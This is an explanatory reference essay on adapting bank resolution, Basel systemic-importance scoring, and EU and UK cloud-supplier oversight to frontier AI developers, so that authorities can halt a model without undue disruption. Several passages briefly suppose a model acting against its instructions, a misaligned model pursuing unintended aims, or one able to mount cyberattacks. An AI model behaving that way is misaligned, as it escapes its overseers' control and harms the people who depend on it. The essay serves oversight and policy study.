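# Systemic-importance regulation from banking and cloud services applied to frontier AI

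## What it means for an AI project to be safely stoppable

Systemic-importance regulation applies to firms whose failure or interruption would seriously damage many others. Most of it dates from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when legislators wanted very large banks to be able to fail without a taxpayer-funded rescue. Since 2022 the European Union and the United Kingdom have written related rules for cloud companies, which rent out the computers and software that many banks now run on. Both sets of rules may be relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government might one day have good reason to halt one of these models but find that too many people depend on it.

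An AI project is safely stoppable when those with the power to halt it can do so with little enough disruption that they would act if the evidence justified it. This takes more than the legal power to order a stop and a working off switch. An authority may have both and still leave a dangerous model running because hospitals, payment firms and software companies have no replacement for it.

### Too big to fail

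A firm is "too big to fail" when investors expect the state to rescue it because its collapse would cost more than the rescue. The phrase became common after 1984, when the US government rescued Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the country's seventh-largest. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, the bank had grown fast in the late 1970s by lending to oil and gas companies with money borrowed on wholesale markets. It had bought many of its loans from Penn Square, a reckless Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. In May 1984, amid rumours that Continental would also fail, large depositors began withdrawing their money electronically, and the bank lost about 30 per cent of its funding in ten days. Insured deposits made up only about 15 per cent of its liabilities, so most of its lenders had good reason to withdraw their money.

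On 17 May three regulators announced a support programme. One of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, although the law capped deposit insurance at $100,000. According to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, the regulators then spent two months looking for a bank to take over Continental and found none. The FDIC eventually took 80 per cent of the holding company. Shareholders lost their investment, the top managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC lost about $1.1 billion, or about 3 per cent of the bank's assets.

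Regulators rescued Continental because at least 180 other banks had substantial sums at stake in it and hundreds relied on it for services. It is less clear whether those banks would have failed. Federal Reserve History notes that later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. Officials paid for the rescue without knowing what a failure would have cost. C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, admitted to Congress that "we don't have a way right now" to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail."

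An earlier episode in the same story is closer to the problem of stopping an AI project. In 1982, after Penn Square failed, Conover and Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. The directors refused. William Isaac, then chairman of the FDIC, remembered them answering that this would be the end of the bank and that the regulators would be to blame. The regulators issued no formal order. "It takes real gumption for a regulator" to accept that responsibility, Isaac said, when the bank is one of the largest in the world and nobody knows what will happen. The FDIC takes this account from the journalist William Greider, and adds that the damage had probably been done by 1982. Even so, the regulators had powers they thought they ought to use, including a cease-and-desist order, and didn't use them because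 they feared the consequences.

In 2008, governments repeatedly had to choose between a disorderly bankruptcy and a bailout, with very little in between. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt that September without receiving public money. In the same week, AIG, an insurer that had sold large banks protection against losses on their investments, received a taxpayer-backed rescue. Several other firms also received rescues around that time. The Congressional Research Service's *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2024) credits the rescues with eventually restoring stability by persuading markets that no more large firms would fail.

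The FDIC calls "too big to fail" a "rather inaccurate sobriquet". The Congressional Research Service finds "too interconnected to fail" more apt, because a firm's size matters less than whether its failure would bring down its partners or remove a key participant from a market.

Rescues also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A bank whose managers expect a bailout can make riskier loans, keep the profit if they pay off and leave the state to cover the losses if they do not. Its creditors, who would normally charge a reckless bank more, stop doing so. Critics of the Continental rescue added that such banks could borrow more cheaply than their smaller rivals. An AI developer could face similar incentives. If its managers believe that nobody would dare to halt their model, they have less reason to prepare for a halt, and some reason to embed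 the model even more deeply in their customers' work.

### Two families of rules

After 2008, legislators tried to create an alternative to bankruptcy and bailout, called resolution. In resolution, an authority manages a bank's failure in an orderly way, keeping its critical functions going and imposing the losses on its owners and creditors. A critical function is an activity whose sudden end would harm the wider economy or public safety. A bank's critical functions include making payments and giving people access to their deposits, but not protecting the shareholders' stake or the chief executive's job. Kathleen Day, who teaches at Johns Hopkins and has written a book on US financial crises, suggested in Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) that "too big to fail" should be "too essential to fail". Resolution goes further by separating the essential activity from the firm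 that carries it out.

The US version came with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act requires large banks to write living wills, which are plans for their own winding-up, and gives the FDIC a special procedure for liquidating a financial firm whose failure would threaten the system. The reasoning, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, was that the state can avoid a bailout if it can wind the firm down safely. As of September 2024, nobody had used the special procedure. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC did not rescue either bank or protect their bondholders, but it used emergency authority to guarantee deposits above the insurance limit. This was a partial success, because the state still protected some of the banks' creditors.

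The second family of rules is called operational resilience. A solvent, well-managed bank can still be unable to serve anyone if a cloud company that holds its records has an outage. Regulators therefore assume that a supplier will fail at some point, and ask whether its customers' services would survive, how long an interruption the customers could bear, what they would switch to, and whether they have ever tried it. Examples are the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, adopted in 2022, and the regime for critical third parties that the UK Parliament created in 2023.

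Resolution and resilience rules define failure differently. Resolution rules deal with a firm that has run out of money, and much of their content is about deciding who takes the loss. Resilience rules deal with a service that has become unavailable for any reason, and they are mainly concerned with how long the outage lasts. An AI developer could go bankrupt while its model still worked perfectly, or have to withdraw its model overnight despite having plenty of money.

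### Four things one might stop

"Shutting down" an AI project can mean four different acts, with different costs and different people to bear them.

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a new model. Nobody outside the developer relies on a model that does not yet exist, so the burden of halting a run falls almost entirely on the developer, whose chips sit idle, whose product is delayed, and who may lose a lead over a rival. The developer can usually save the state of the run and resume it later. Halting a run does not affect models the developer has already finished.

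Developers also use their own models internally to write code, do research and help build the next model. Stopping internal use does not immediately affect the public service. But if engineers rely on the model to maintain that service or to study the hazard that prompted the stop, that work suffers too. Internal use is also the hardest kind for outsiders to observe, so they are least able to verify that it has ended.

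When a developer stops public service, customers lose access to the model, as happened with two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026, so the harm falls on people outside the company. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, observe that a provider can cut off access unilaterally, and that this could be catastrophic for businesses built on top of the model. The developer's staff can still use the model after the service is withdrawn, because its weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, stay on the developer's computers.

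Finally, a company's collapse can leave the dangerous part of a project intact, even though closing the company may seem the most thorough way to stop it. In *What if Facebook goes down?*, Öhman and Aggarwal (2020) point out that insolvency would probably force Facebook to sell its assets, including its users' data, to the highest bidder. A failed AI developer's creditors would have the same interest in selling its model weights, while the employees who knew how to guard them would be looking for other work. A company can also close a service and remain healthy, as Google did when it shut down the consumer version of its social network Google+. An order to stop therefore has to specify which of the four it covers, and an authority that closes one may have to close another too.

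### Ending a firm and ending a function

Bank resolution lets the legal entity fail while its functions continue, but when a model is dangerous, the function itself must end and something else must replace it. This is the main difference, and it limits how much of the banking rulebook can be applied to AI.

When a bank fails, its payment services still work, so another bank can take over the accounts and customers may notice little change. A similar transfer would not help if the problem were an AI developer's model, because the new owner would acquire the hazard along with the customers. Öhman and Aggarwal proposed that a regulator should be able to require a failing technology company to keep its essential services running or help move them to another provider. That power is sensible when an AI developer is insolvent but its model is sound. If the model has begun to act against its instructions,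 or gives strangers usable help with weapons, the authority must not keep the service running.

If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and that model has to be stopped, the hospital must be able to keep working by falling back on an older model, another supplier, simpler software or people. Operational resilience is the closer analogy here because it starts with the customer who has lost a supplier. However, a cloud outage usually ends when engineers restore the same service, whereas a dangerous model might never be restored.

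A rival's model is not always a safe replacement. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from correlated failures, in which several models fail together because their developers trained them on similar data or used similar designs. If the reason for a stop applies to the whole class of models, switching to another model in that class would not solve the problem, and customers would need a different kind of fallback.

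### When a stop is worth its cost

How strong must the evidence be before an authority halts a project? The following rule is a simplification made for this reference and comes from no statute or paper. Let C be the cost of the stop, H the harm that it would prevent, and p the probability that the harm will occur if the project runs on. Letting it run has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping costs C for certain. The stop is justified when p × H exceeds C, which is to say when

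p > C/H.

In a hypothetical example, if a stop would cost $50 billion and the harm would come to $1 trillion, the authority should act once the probability of harm passes 5 per cent. If customers and the developer prepare well enough to cut the cost of a stop to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. If nobody prepares, and dependence grows until a stop would cost $200 billion, it rises to 20 per cent. The model is no safer in this last case, but the authority needs much better evidence to justify acting, and early evidence about a new hazard is seldom good.

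The value of preparation can be calculated the same way. Suppose the evidence supports a 3 per cent probability of harm, which makes the expected harm $30 billion. If stopping the project would cost $50 billion, the authority lets it run and accepts the expected harm. If preparation has reduced the cost of stopping to $10 billion, the authority orders the stop. Preparation then saves an expected $20 billion, less its own cost. At a probability of half a per cent, the expected harm would be $5 billion, so the authority would not order a stop in either case and preparation would save nothing on that occasion.

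C can also grow without anyone choosing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) outlines a path on which delegation and institutional dependence gradually weaken people's ability to direct events. The paper is a conceptual analysis without measurements, and it notes that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome, since people may keep their decision rights, their replacement options and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. Those are roughly the things that keep C low.

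H is usually the least reliable number in the rule. For a harm without precedent, two honest analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred, and their thresholds would differ by the same factor. If the harm is irreversible, money may be the wrong measure. C is uncertain too, as Continental showed, and an official who cannot estimate the cost of a stop will be tempted to assume it is very high.

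A stop may also prevent only part of the harm, perhaps because a rival has a similar model or a thief has copied the weights. If it would prevent half, the threshold doubles, from 5 to 10 per cent in the first example. But an authority can usually choose a partial stop, such as blocking one capability, suspending one group of customers or pausing a training run for a month while it looks for better evidence. These options differ in how much disruption they cause and how much harm they prevent, so each has its own threshold. A partial stop that causes little disruption may be justified long before a full one.

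The rule treats C and H as if they fell on the same person, but in practice the customers and the developer bear C, while H may fall on people in other countries who never used the model. The official who gives the order also has a personal reason to hesitate, because people will see the damage from a stop but not the catastrophe it prevented. Continental's directors understood this when they told the regulators who would get the blame. With a lower C, the official has less damage to answer for if the order is a mistake, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

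### From banks to AI developers

The comparison with banks reached technology policy about ten years after Dodd-Frank. In a late 2020 Brookings commentary, *The tech industry needs regulation for its systemically important companies*, Mark MacCarthy recalls first hearing it as a casual suggestion from Phil Verveer, a former US competition and communications official. In August 2020, Verveer, Tom Wheeler and Gene Kimmelman published a report through Harvard's Shorenstein Center that called for a new digital platform agency. Its tasks would include identifying the companies that matter to digital markets as systemically important institutions matter to finance. They would judge a company by whether its failure would cascade, so it need not be enormous to qualify.

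New York's financial regulator came to a similar view after hackers took over the Twitter accounts of digital-currency firms and tried to defraud the firms' customers. Although Twitter was not part of the financial industry, its poor security had put financial companies at risk. The regulator called for an expert agency to supervise the largest social media companies, with stress tests for threats such as cyberattacks and election interference.

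Stress tests are meant to keep a company from failing. Öhman and Aggarwal, also writing in August 2020, asked what would happen if Facebook did close. Their examples included places such as Laos, where Facebook had in effect become the web, and news outlets that had reportedly lost more than half their traffic overnight after a change to its ranking algorithm. The effects would depend largely on how quickly it closed, since a slow decline would give people time to move. They also noted that a company might drop an unprofitable service that whole communities still relied on. They proposed a category of "systemically important technological institutions", with duties to plan for failure and a procedure for winding down in an orderly way, though they acknowledged that the analogy with banks has evident limits. *Systemically Important Technology*, published later in the *Texas Law Review*, set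 out a fuller design, with a designation process and a Technology Stability Oversight Council modelled on the oversight of finance.

Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to AI models in 2023. Training a leading model costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little, so they expected the market to end up with very few providers and a single model to be used in search, customer service, design and manufacturing at once. An error in that model could then bring an industry to a halt. Bank regulation requires large banks to hold capital against their risks, and Vipra and Korinek suggested that frontier AI developers might similarly have to spend a proportionate amount on safety research. They also suggested reliability requirements to protect businesses that would struggle to switch providers, and interoperability to make switching easier. In the rule above, safety research makes the harm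 less likely and interoperability lowers C.

The EU's AI Act has since borrowed the term "systemic risk" from finance but given it a different meaning. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the Act applies the term chiefly to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes those capabilities from the amount of computation used in training. They object that research on finance locates systemic risk in the connections between institutions, and that a smaller model deep inside critical infrastructure could escape the Act's definition. The two meanings correspond roughly to the two sides of the rule. Dangerous capabilities affect H and its probability, while systemic importance, the damage that a firm's absence would do, affects C. A newly trained model with no customers can be very dangerous but easy to withdraw, while an older one that thousands of businesses rely on may be harmless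 but very disruptive to withdraw. A developer becomes hard to stop, in the sense that matters here, when its model is both dangerous and disruptive to withdraw.

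## Deciding which AI developers are systemically important

Designation is the formal decision that a firm is systemically important and must follow extra rules. A regime for stopping AI projects has to begin with designation, because an authority cannot demand a shutdown plan from every company that trains a model, and the companies it leaves out may have no plan when the authority needs one. Financial authorities have used three methods since 2008. They score global banks by formula, they judged American non-banks case by case, and they choose technology suppliers by studying which financial firms rely on them. The EU's AI Act uses a fourth method, which starts from the amount of computation used to train a model.

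### The score for global banks

Every year, central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres score the world's largest banks using *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the rulebook they agree on through the Basel Committee. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do. The Committee deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is, so a reckless bank and a prudent one with the same business get the same score. In the rule p > C/H, the score is an estimate of something close to C, the cost of doing without the firm.

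The supervisors begin with a sample: the 75 largest banks, any others designated the year before, and any that national supervisors add. All of them report the same twelve indicators. For each indicator, the supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for the sample and express the share in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20 per cent of the final score:

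- size, which is the bank's total exposures;
- cross-jurisdictional activity, its claims and liabilities abroad;
- interconnectedness, which covers what it owes to other financial firms, what they owe to it, and the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, measured by the payments it handles, the assets it holds for clients and the securities it underwrites;
- complexity, measured by its derivatives, its trading securities and the assets that are hardest to value.

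The supervisors average the indicators within each category and then average the five categories. A hypothetical bank with 4 per cent of the sample's size, interconnectedness and complexity, 5 per cent of its substitutability and 3 per cent of its cross-jurisdictional activity would score 4 per cent, or 400 basis points. Any bank that scores above the cut-off of 130 basis points is globally systemically important, and its score decides its bucket. A companion chapter, the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, gives the surcharge for each bucket. The surcharge is extra shareholders' equity that the bank must have, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

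| Bucket | Score in basis points | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The hypothetical bank falls in bucket 3 and needs an extra 2 per cent. These figures come from the text that took effect in December 2019, and S&P Global (2025) reported the same surcharges for the lowest three buckets in November 2025. A newer version of the scoring chapter, the Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the list of these banks. In November 2025 it kept 29 banks on the list (Financial Stability Board, 2025). It moved Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China up to bucket 3 and Deutsche Bank down to bucket 1, mostly because the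 complexity of banks' business had changed.

The top bucket was empty at the start, and if a bank ever fills it, the Committee will add a higher one, so that banks always face a higher surcharge for becoming more important. Supervisors can override the formula, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case for lowering the bank's surcharge than for raising it. That last rule would be useful in an AI regime, because a government may be reluctant to burden a developer it regards as a national champion.

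The Committee's cap on the substitutability category would transfer badly to AI developers. The Committee set the cap at 500 basis points because, when it tried the formula on three years of data, the category raised the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting by more than it had intended. In its worked example, a hypothetical bank holds a fifth of all assets in custody and has a substitutability score of about 837. The cap cuts this to 500 and the bank's final score to 283, which puts it in bucket 2. Without the cap, it would score 350 and fall in bucket 3. The cap is defensible for banks, since the surcharge is meant to cover several kinds of damage. But an AI developer is hard to stop mainly because its customers cannot replace it, and a cap would most understate this for the developers that are hardest to replace.

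The scores are also relative, so no score would change if every bank in the sample doubled its business. Similarly, if hospitals, banks and utilities all came to rely twice as heavily on the same few AI developers in the same proportions, each developer's share would not change, but stopping any of them would do more harm. An AI score would therefore also need some absolute measures, such as the number of hospitals that could not admit patients without a given model.

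Firms can also adjust their behaviour to suit any published formula. According to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024), a study found that global banks appeared to have adjusted their balance sheets after the framework came in. In March 2024, regulators proposed measures against what they called "unacceptable" attempts to avoid heavier capital requirements. The Committee wanted some adjustment, since a bank that really becomes less important deserves a lower surcharge. Adjustment is a problem when a bank changes only the numbers that supervisors look at. An AI developer could do the same by routing customers through resellers, so that it appeared to have only a few customers.

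### The American non-banks

The formula covers only banks. The rescue of AIG had shown that other companies could be just as dangerous to the financial system, so the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group made up mostly of financial regulators and chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Act let the Council designate a nonbank financial company as systemically important if serious financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability.

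The Council designated four companies: AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential in September 2013 and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 none of them was still designated. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to changes in the companies' business, court decisions and a change of philosophy among the Council's leaders. GE Capital lost its designation in June 2016 after selling much of its business, which was arguably a success, because the extra rules had given it a reason to shrink. The Council removed AIG's designation in September 2017 and Prudential's a year later.

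MetLife challenged its designation in court, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck it down as arbitrary. She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance without explanation. The Council had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and assessed only the effects. It had not estimated the losses to MetLife's partners or shown how those losses would destabilise the wider market. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the Supreme Court had held in 2015, in a case about power-station emissions, that a regulator must normally weigh the costs of its rules. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018.

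The Basel method deliberately assumes distress, but the court objected when the Council did the same, because the Council had promised to assess how likely distress was. An AI developer facing designation would very likely make all of MetLife's arguments: that nobody had shown its model was likely to be withdrawn, that the estimated damage to customers was guesswork, and that the authority had ignored the cost of compliance. Legislators who want designation to depend only on the damage from a firm's absence should say so in the statute, and also specify whether compliance costs count. The authority would still need credible estimates of the damage, so it would need data about customers before opening a case.

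The Council then changed its method with each administration. Under 2019 guidance, it was to address risky activities first, through existing regulators, and designate a company only as a last resort, after comparing costs with benefits and assessing how likely the company was to get into distress. In 2023 the Council removed those steps as "unwarranted hurdles". A March 2026 proposal would restore some of them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites this history as evidence that even mature designation regimes are subject to political cycles.

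Activity-based regulation has some appeal for AI because a rule can apply whoever made the model. A health regulator could, for example, require every hospital to have a fallback for any model used in triage. But the Congressional Research Service points out that some activities are risky because a few large firms dominate them, and that regulators rarely introduced activity-based rules after the 2019 guidance prioritized them. Activity-based rules can be combined with designation, so that hospitals are prepared and a regulator also has direct authority over the developer.

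The Federal Reserve also never finished the special requirements for the four companies, amid criticism that rules for banks did not fit insurers and lenders. So the government spent years defending designations that had only part of their intended effect. Regulators would avoid this by deciding what designated AI developers must do before deciding which developers to designate.

### Technology suppliers in the EU and the UK

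For cloud companies, regulators start with the customers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), every EU bank, insurer and investment firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use those registers to identify the suppliers the financial sector depends on.

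DORA gives the European Supervisory Authorities four criteria for deciding whether a supplier is critical: how far financial services would suffer if it had a large-scale failure, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. The authorities first compare each supplier with numerical minimums, such as the share of financial firms that use it and the share of the sector's assets those firms hold. They then look more closely at the suppliers that meet these minimums, with more room for judgement. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), each supplier assessed as critical received a notice and could submit a reasoned statement before the final decision.

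In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, with 19 names. It included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, along with the London Stock Exchange Group, the telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, as reported in National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

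The British test is shorter. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that receive them. Substitutability is not a listed factor, though a supplier that firms could replace within an hour would be unlikely to threaten stability. The Treasury normally waits for a recommendation from the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators, but can act without one. The supplier then usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury about three more to decide. Parliament does not debate or vote on the decision.

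The Treasury designates a legal entity, while the regulators oversee only the entity's services that matter to the financial system. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited, which are all regional subsidiaries. A British designation of an AI developer might likewise apply to a local sales company, while the computers that run the model and the people who could switch it off were in California. The Basel Committee avoids this problem by scoring the whole banking group.

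In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate, by the end of the year, the AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. The committee later welcomed the July decisions and added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as financial companies use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. On 17 November the Treasury designated five more suppliers, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which brought the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

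None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer, and neither is any of the 19 on the EU list. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* described the EU list as unchanged in July 2026. Google and Microsoft develop models, but they are on the lists because of their cloud businesses. The British regulators periodically review which of a designated company's services are material, so if banks came to rely on a model they rent from one of these cloud companies, the regulators could treat that service as material without a new designation. A developer that sold the same model directly would not be covered until the Treasury had completed the full designation process.

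This may be a fair assessment of the present risk to British finance, because financial firms can rely on a cloud company for nearly everything they do, and on an AI model for less. But it is a poor guide to how much stopping a model would disrupt the wider economy. Both regimes count only financial customers, so neither would take account of a developer whose model ran in every hospital in Europe but in no bank.

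The British timetable is also slow compared with AI development. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching the cloud companies since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that they needed more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they applied to no company until the first designations 18 months later. In the five years from the committee's conclusion to those designations, AI developers went through several generations of models. Now that the law exists, a new designation should take about six months.

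### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk.

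Compute is useful as a trigger because the developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model has no customers to count. An authority that wants to halt a training run needs a trigger of this kind, because a dependence test could not apply until much later. However, compute is an indirect measure of capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a model that needed 10^25 FLOP a few years ago may need much less today.

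The Commission can also add a model to the category even if it falls below the threshold, and the number of users is one of the factors it weighs. It may presume that a model has a high impact because of its reach if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the number of users is a poor measure of dependence. Ten thousand firms that draft emails with a model could change supplier in an afternoon, whereas three companies that have built it into hospital record systems might need a year, and every hospital they serve would have to wait for them.

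### Mehta's Systemically Important AI Institution

Mehta's paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, adapts the global bank regime to AI developers. It proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have consequences for the whole AI ecosystem because of their capabilities, concentration of computing power or integration into other companies' products. Designation would apply to the laboratory, would not depend on any single model, and would bring stricter requirements for safety testing, audits and disclosure. Mehta considers the AI Act's systemic-risk category the nearest existing precedent.

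The proposal belongs to a larger scheme for overseeing the models that laboratories use internally, before or without releasing them. Its main risk measure is called Effective Compute-at-Risk. For a model m,

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m).

Here C is the effective compute used in training, not the cost C in the stopping rule. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the industry's most autonomous system so far. R is its reach, also on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the share of downstream users and systems that the model could affect if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has a reach near zero, so its score is also near zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for any sufficiently capable model, since a developer can connect a sealed model to the outside world very quickly.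 The overseer would also recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed.

The measure combines capability with reach, but it leaves out the effect of stopping a model, so it only appears to address the weakness of the AI Act. R describes how many people a misbehaving model could hurt, which belongs with H, the harm, whereas the effect of a stop depends on how many people would be hurt if the model disappeared. The two often go together, but a popular chatbot for writing party invitations has great reach and nobody would suffer much without it. A modest program that matches blood donations to patients might be very hard to do without, yet have so little autonomy that its ECAR was close to zero. Mehta's wider test for designation also includes downstream integration, which is closer to dependence, but the paper describes it in general terms and leaves the operational detail to a pilot.

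Mehta acknowledges the measurement problem. Banking supervisors needed decades of compulsory reporting before they could measure how closely banks were connected, and nothing similar exists for AI. A laboratory's capabilities do not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor could check. Laboratories would also have an incentive to choose flattering values for A and R, much as banks choose favourable assumptions when they calculate their own risks. To limit this in banking, the Basel rules do not let a bank's own calculation reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. For AI, Mehta suggests standard tables for assigning A and R, publication of both the laboratory's figure and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

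### Two invented developers

Suppose a company called Arden has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the AI Act's threshold. Tests suggest the model could run a damaging cyberattack with little help. Arden uses it internally and has sold access to thirty research groups. A second company, Bexley, has a much simpler model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which summarises medical records and checks prescriptions. Nobody has found a dangerous capability in it. Almost half of a country's hospitals use it, and most would need nine months to replace it.

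An authority that designates developers by training compute would designate Arden but not Bexley. To designate by dependence instead, it could adapt the Basel score to use five measures, invented here for illustration: share of all use, number of other products built on the model, difficulty of replacement, complexity of the connections to customers' systems, and cross-border use. If Arden's shares on these measures were 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 2 and 0.5 per cent, its average would be 0.7 per cent, or 70 basis points, well below the cut-off of 130. If Bexley's were 6, 9, 20, 3 and 2 per cent, its average would be 8 per cent, or 800 basis points. Copying Basel's cap as well would reduce Bexley's share for difficulty of replacement from 20 to 5 per cent and its score to 500, still above the cut-off.

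| The authority designates a developer with | Arden | Bexley |
|---|---|---|
| high capability | yes | no |
| high dependence | no | yes |
| both | no | no |
| either | yes | yes |

Both mistakes are harmful, in different ways. If the authority overlooks Arden, nobody outside the company may know that a dangerous model exists or be ready to stop it. If halting Arden would cost $1 billion and the possible harm is $1 trillion, the stopping rule says that an authority should act once the probability of harm passes 0.1 per cent, but it can do so only if it is watching. If the authority overlooks Bexley, the hospitals will have no plan for the company's bankruptcy or a long outage. Suppose that Bexley's sudden withdrawal would cost $80 billion and the worst harm its model might do is $5 billion. No probability of harm would then justify an abrupt stop, and a regulator that found a fault would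 want it repaired or the model phased out slowly.

Requiring both conditions would single out the developers that are hardest to stop. But by the time a developer meets both, its customers already depend on it, and preparing them is slower and more expensive than it would have been earlier. Designating developers that meet either condition avoids that delay but covers more companies. If every designated company had the same duties, Bexley would have to pay for cyberattack tests that its model does not need, and Arden would have to pay for a hospital continuity plan even though it serves no hospitals.

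It is better to keep the two assessments separate and attach duties to each. A highly capable developer would have to meet security requirements, test for dangerous abilities and be ready to halt a training run or internal use. A developer that customers depend on heavily would have to help them prepare for the withdrawal of its service, as cloud companies increasingly must. A developer that met both conditions would also need a full shutdown plan and the money to carry it out. Multiplying everything into one number, as ECAR does, would conceal which kind of problem the authority was facing. Arden, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.01, scores 1.6 × 10^24. Bexley, with an autonomy of 0.1 and a reach of 0.6, scores 3.6 × 10^23. Arden's score is a little over four times higher, but the scores don't show that Arden needs guarding while Bexley's customers need a substitute for its service.

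Suppose Bexley retires its old model and rents Arden's instead. Its product looks the same to doctors. Arden has gained one customer, so a register that recorded only direct contracts would show almost no change, yet nearly half the country's hospitals now depend on a model that can attack computer systems. Arden's reach rises to Bexley's 0.6, and its ECAR rises sixtyfold to 9.6 × 10^25. The cost of stopping Arden's model rises from $1 billion to perhaps $80 billion, which raises the probability of harm needed to justify stopping it from 0.1 to 8 per cent.

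A software company might make this change in a week, while the British process would take about six months to respond. DORA's coverage of subcontractors would help the authority find the connection if the hospitals or Bexley had to report it. The authority could gain time by borrowing from the Basel method, which requires banks in the sample to supply their data before anyone decides whether they are systemically important. A developer whose model passed a capability threshold could likewise have to report its direct and indirect customers from the first day, and give notice before a critical service came to rely on the model. The authority would then learn about the new supplier while the hospitals could still go back to the old one.

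## Preparing customers to do without the provider

Once an authority knows which AI developers matter most, it can make stopping them less disruptive by preparing their customers. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already require each bank or insurer to record its technology suppliers, decide how much disruption its services can bear, and plan how it would leave a supplier. These duties remain when a government designates the supplier. In July 2026, the UK Treasury told Parliament that designation did not reduce firms' own responsibility for managing the risks (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

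### The register of information

DORA requires each firm to fill in a register, a set of linked tables, for itself and for any group it belongs to. One table lists the firm's technology contracts. Others record which business function each contract supports, how quickly the firm would need to restore that function after an interruption, and how hard the supplier would be to replace, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". For its most important services, the firm also states whether it has an exit plan and whether it has identified another supplier.

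The templates that the European Commission (2024) adopted also cover the supply chain behind each contract. The firm gives its direct supplier rank 1 and gives subcontractors higher numbers. Suppose a bank rents a fraud-checking program from a software company, the program sends queries to a frontier AI developer's model, and the model runs on a cloud company's computers. The bank would enter the software company at rank 1, the AI developer at rank 2 and the cloud company at rank 3. If several hundred banks entered the same developer at rank 2, the authorities could see a dependence that did not appear in any bank's list of direct contracts.

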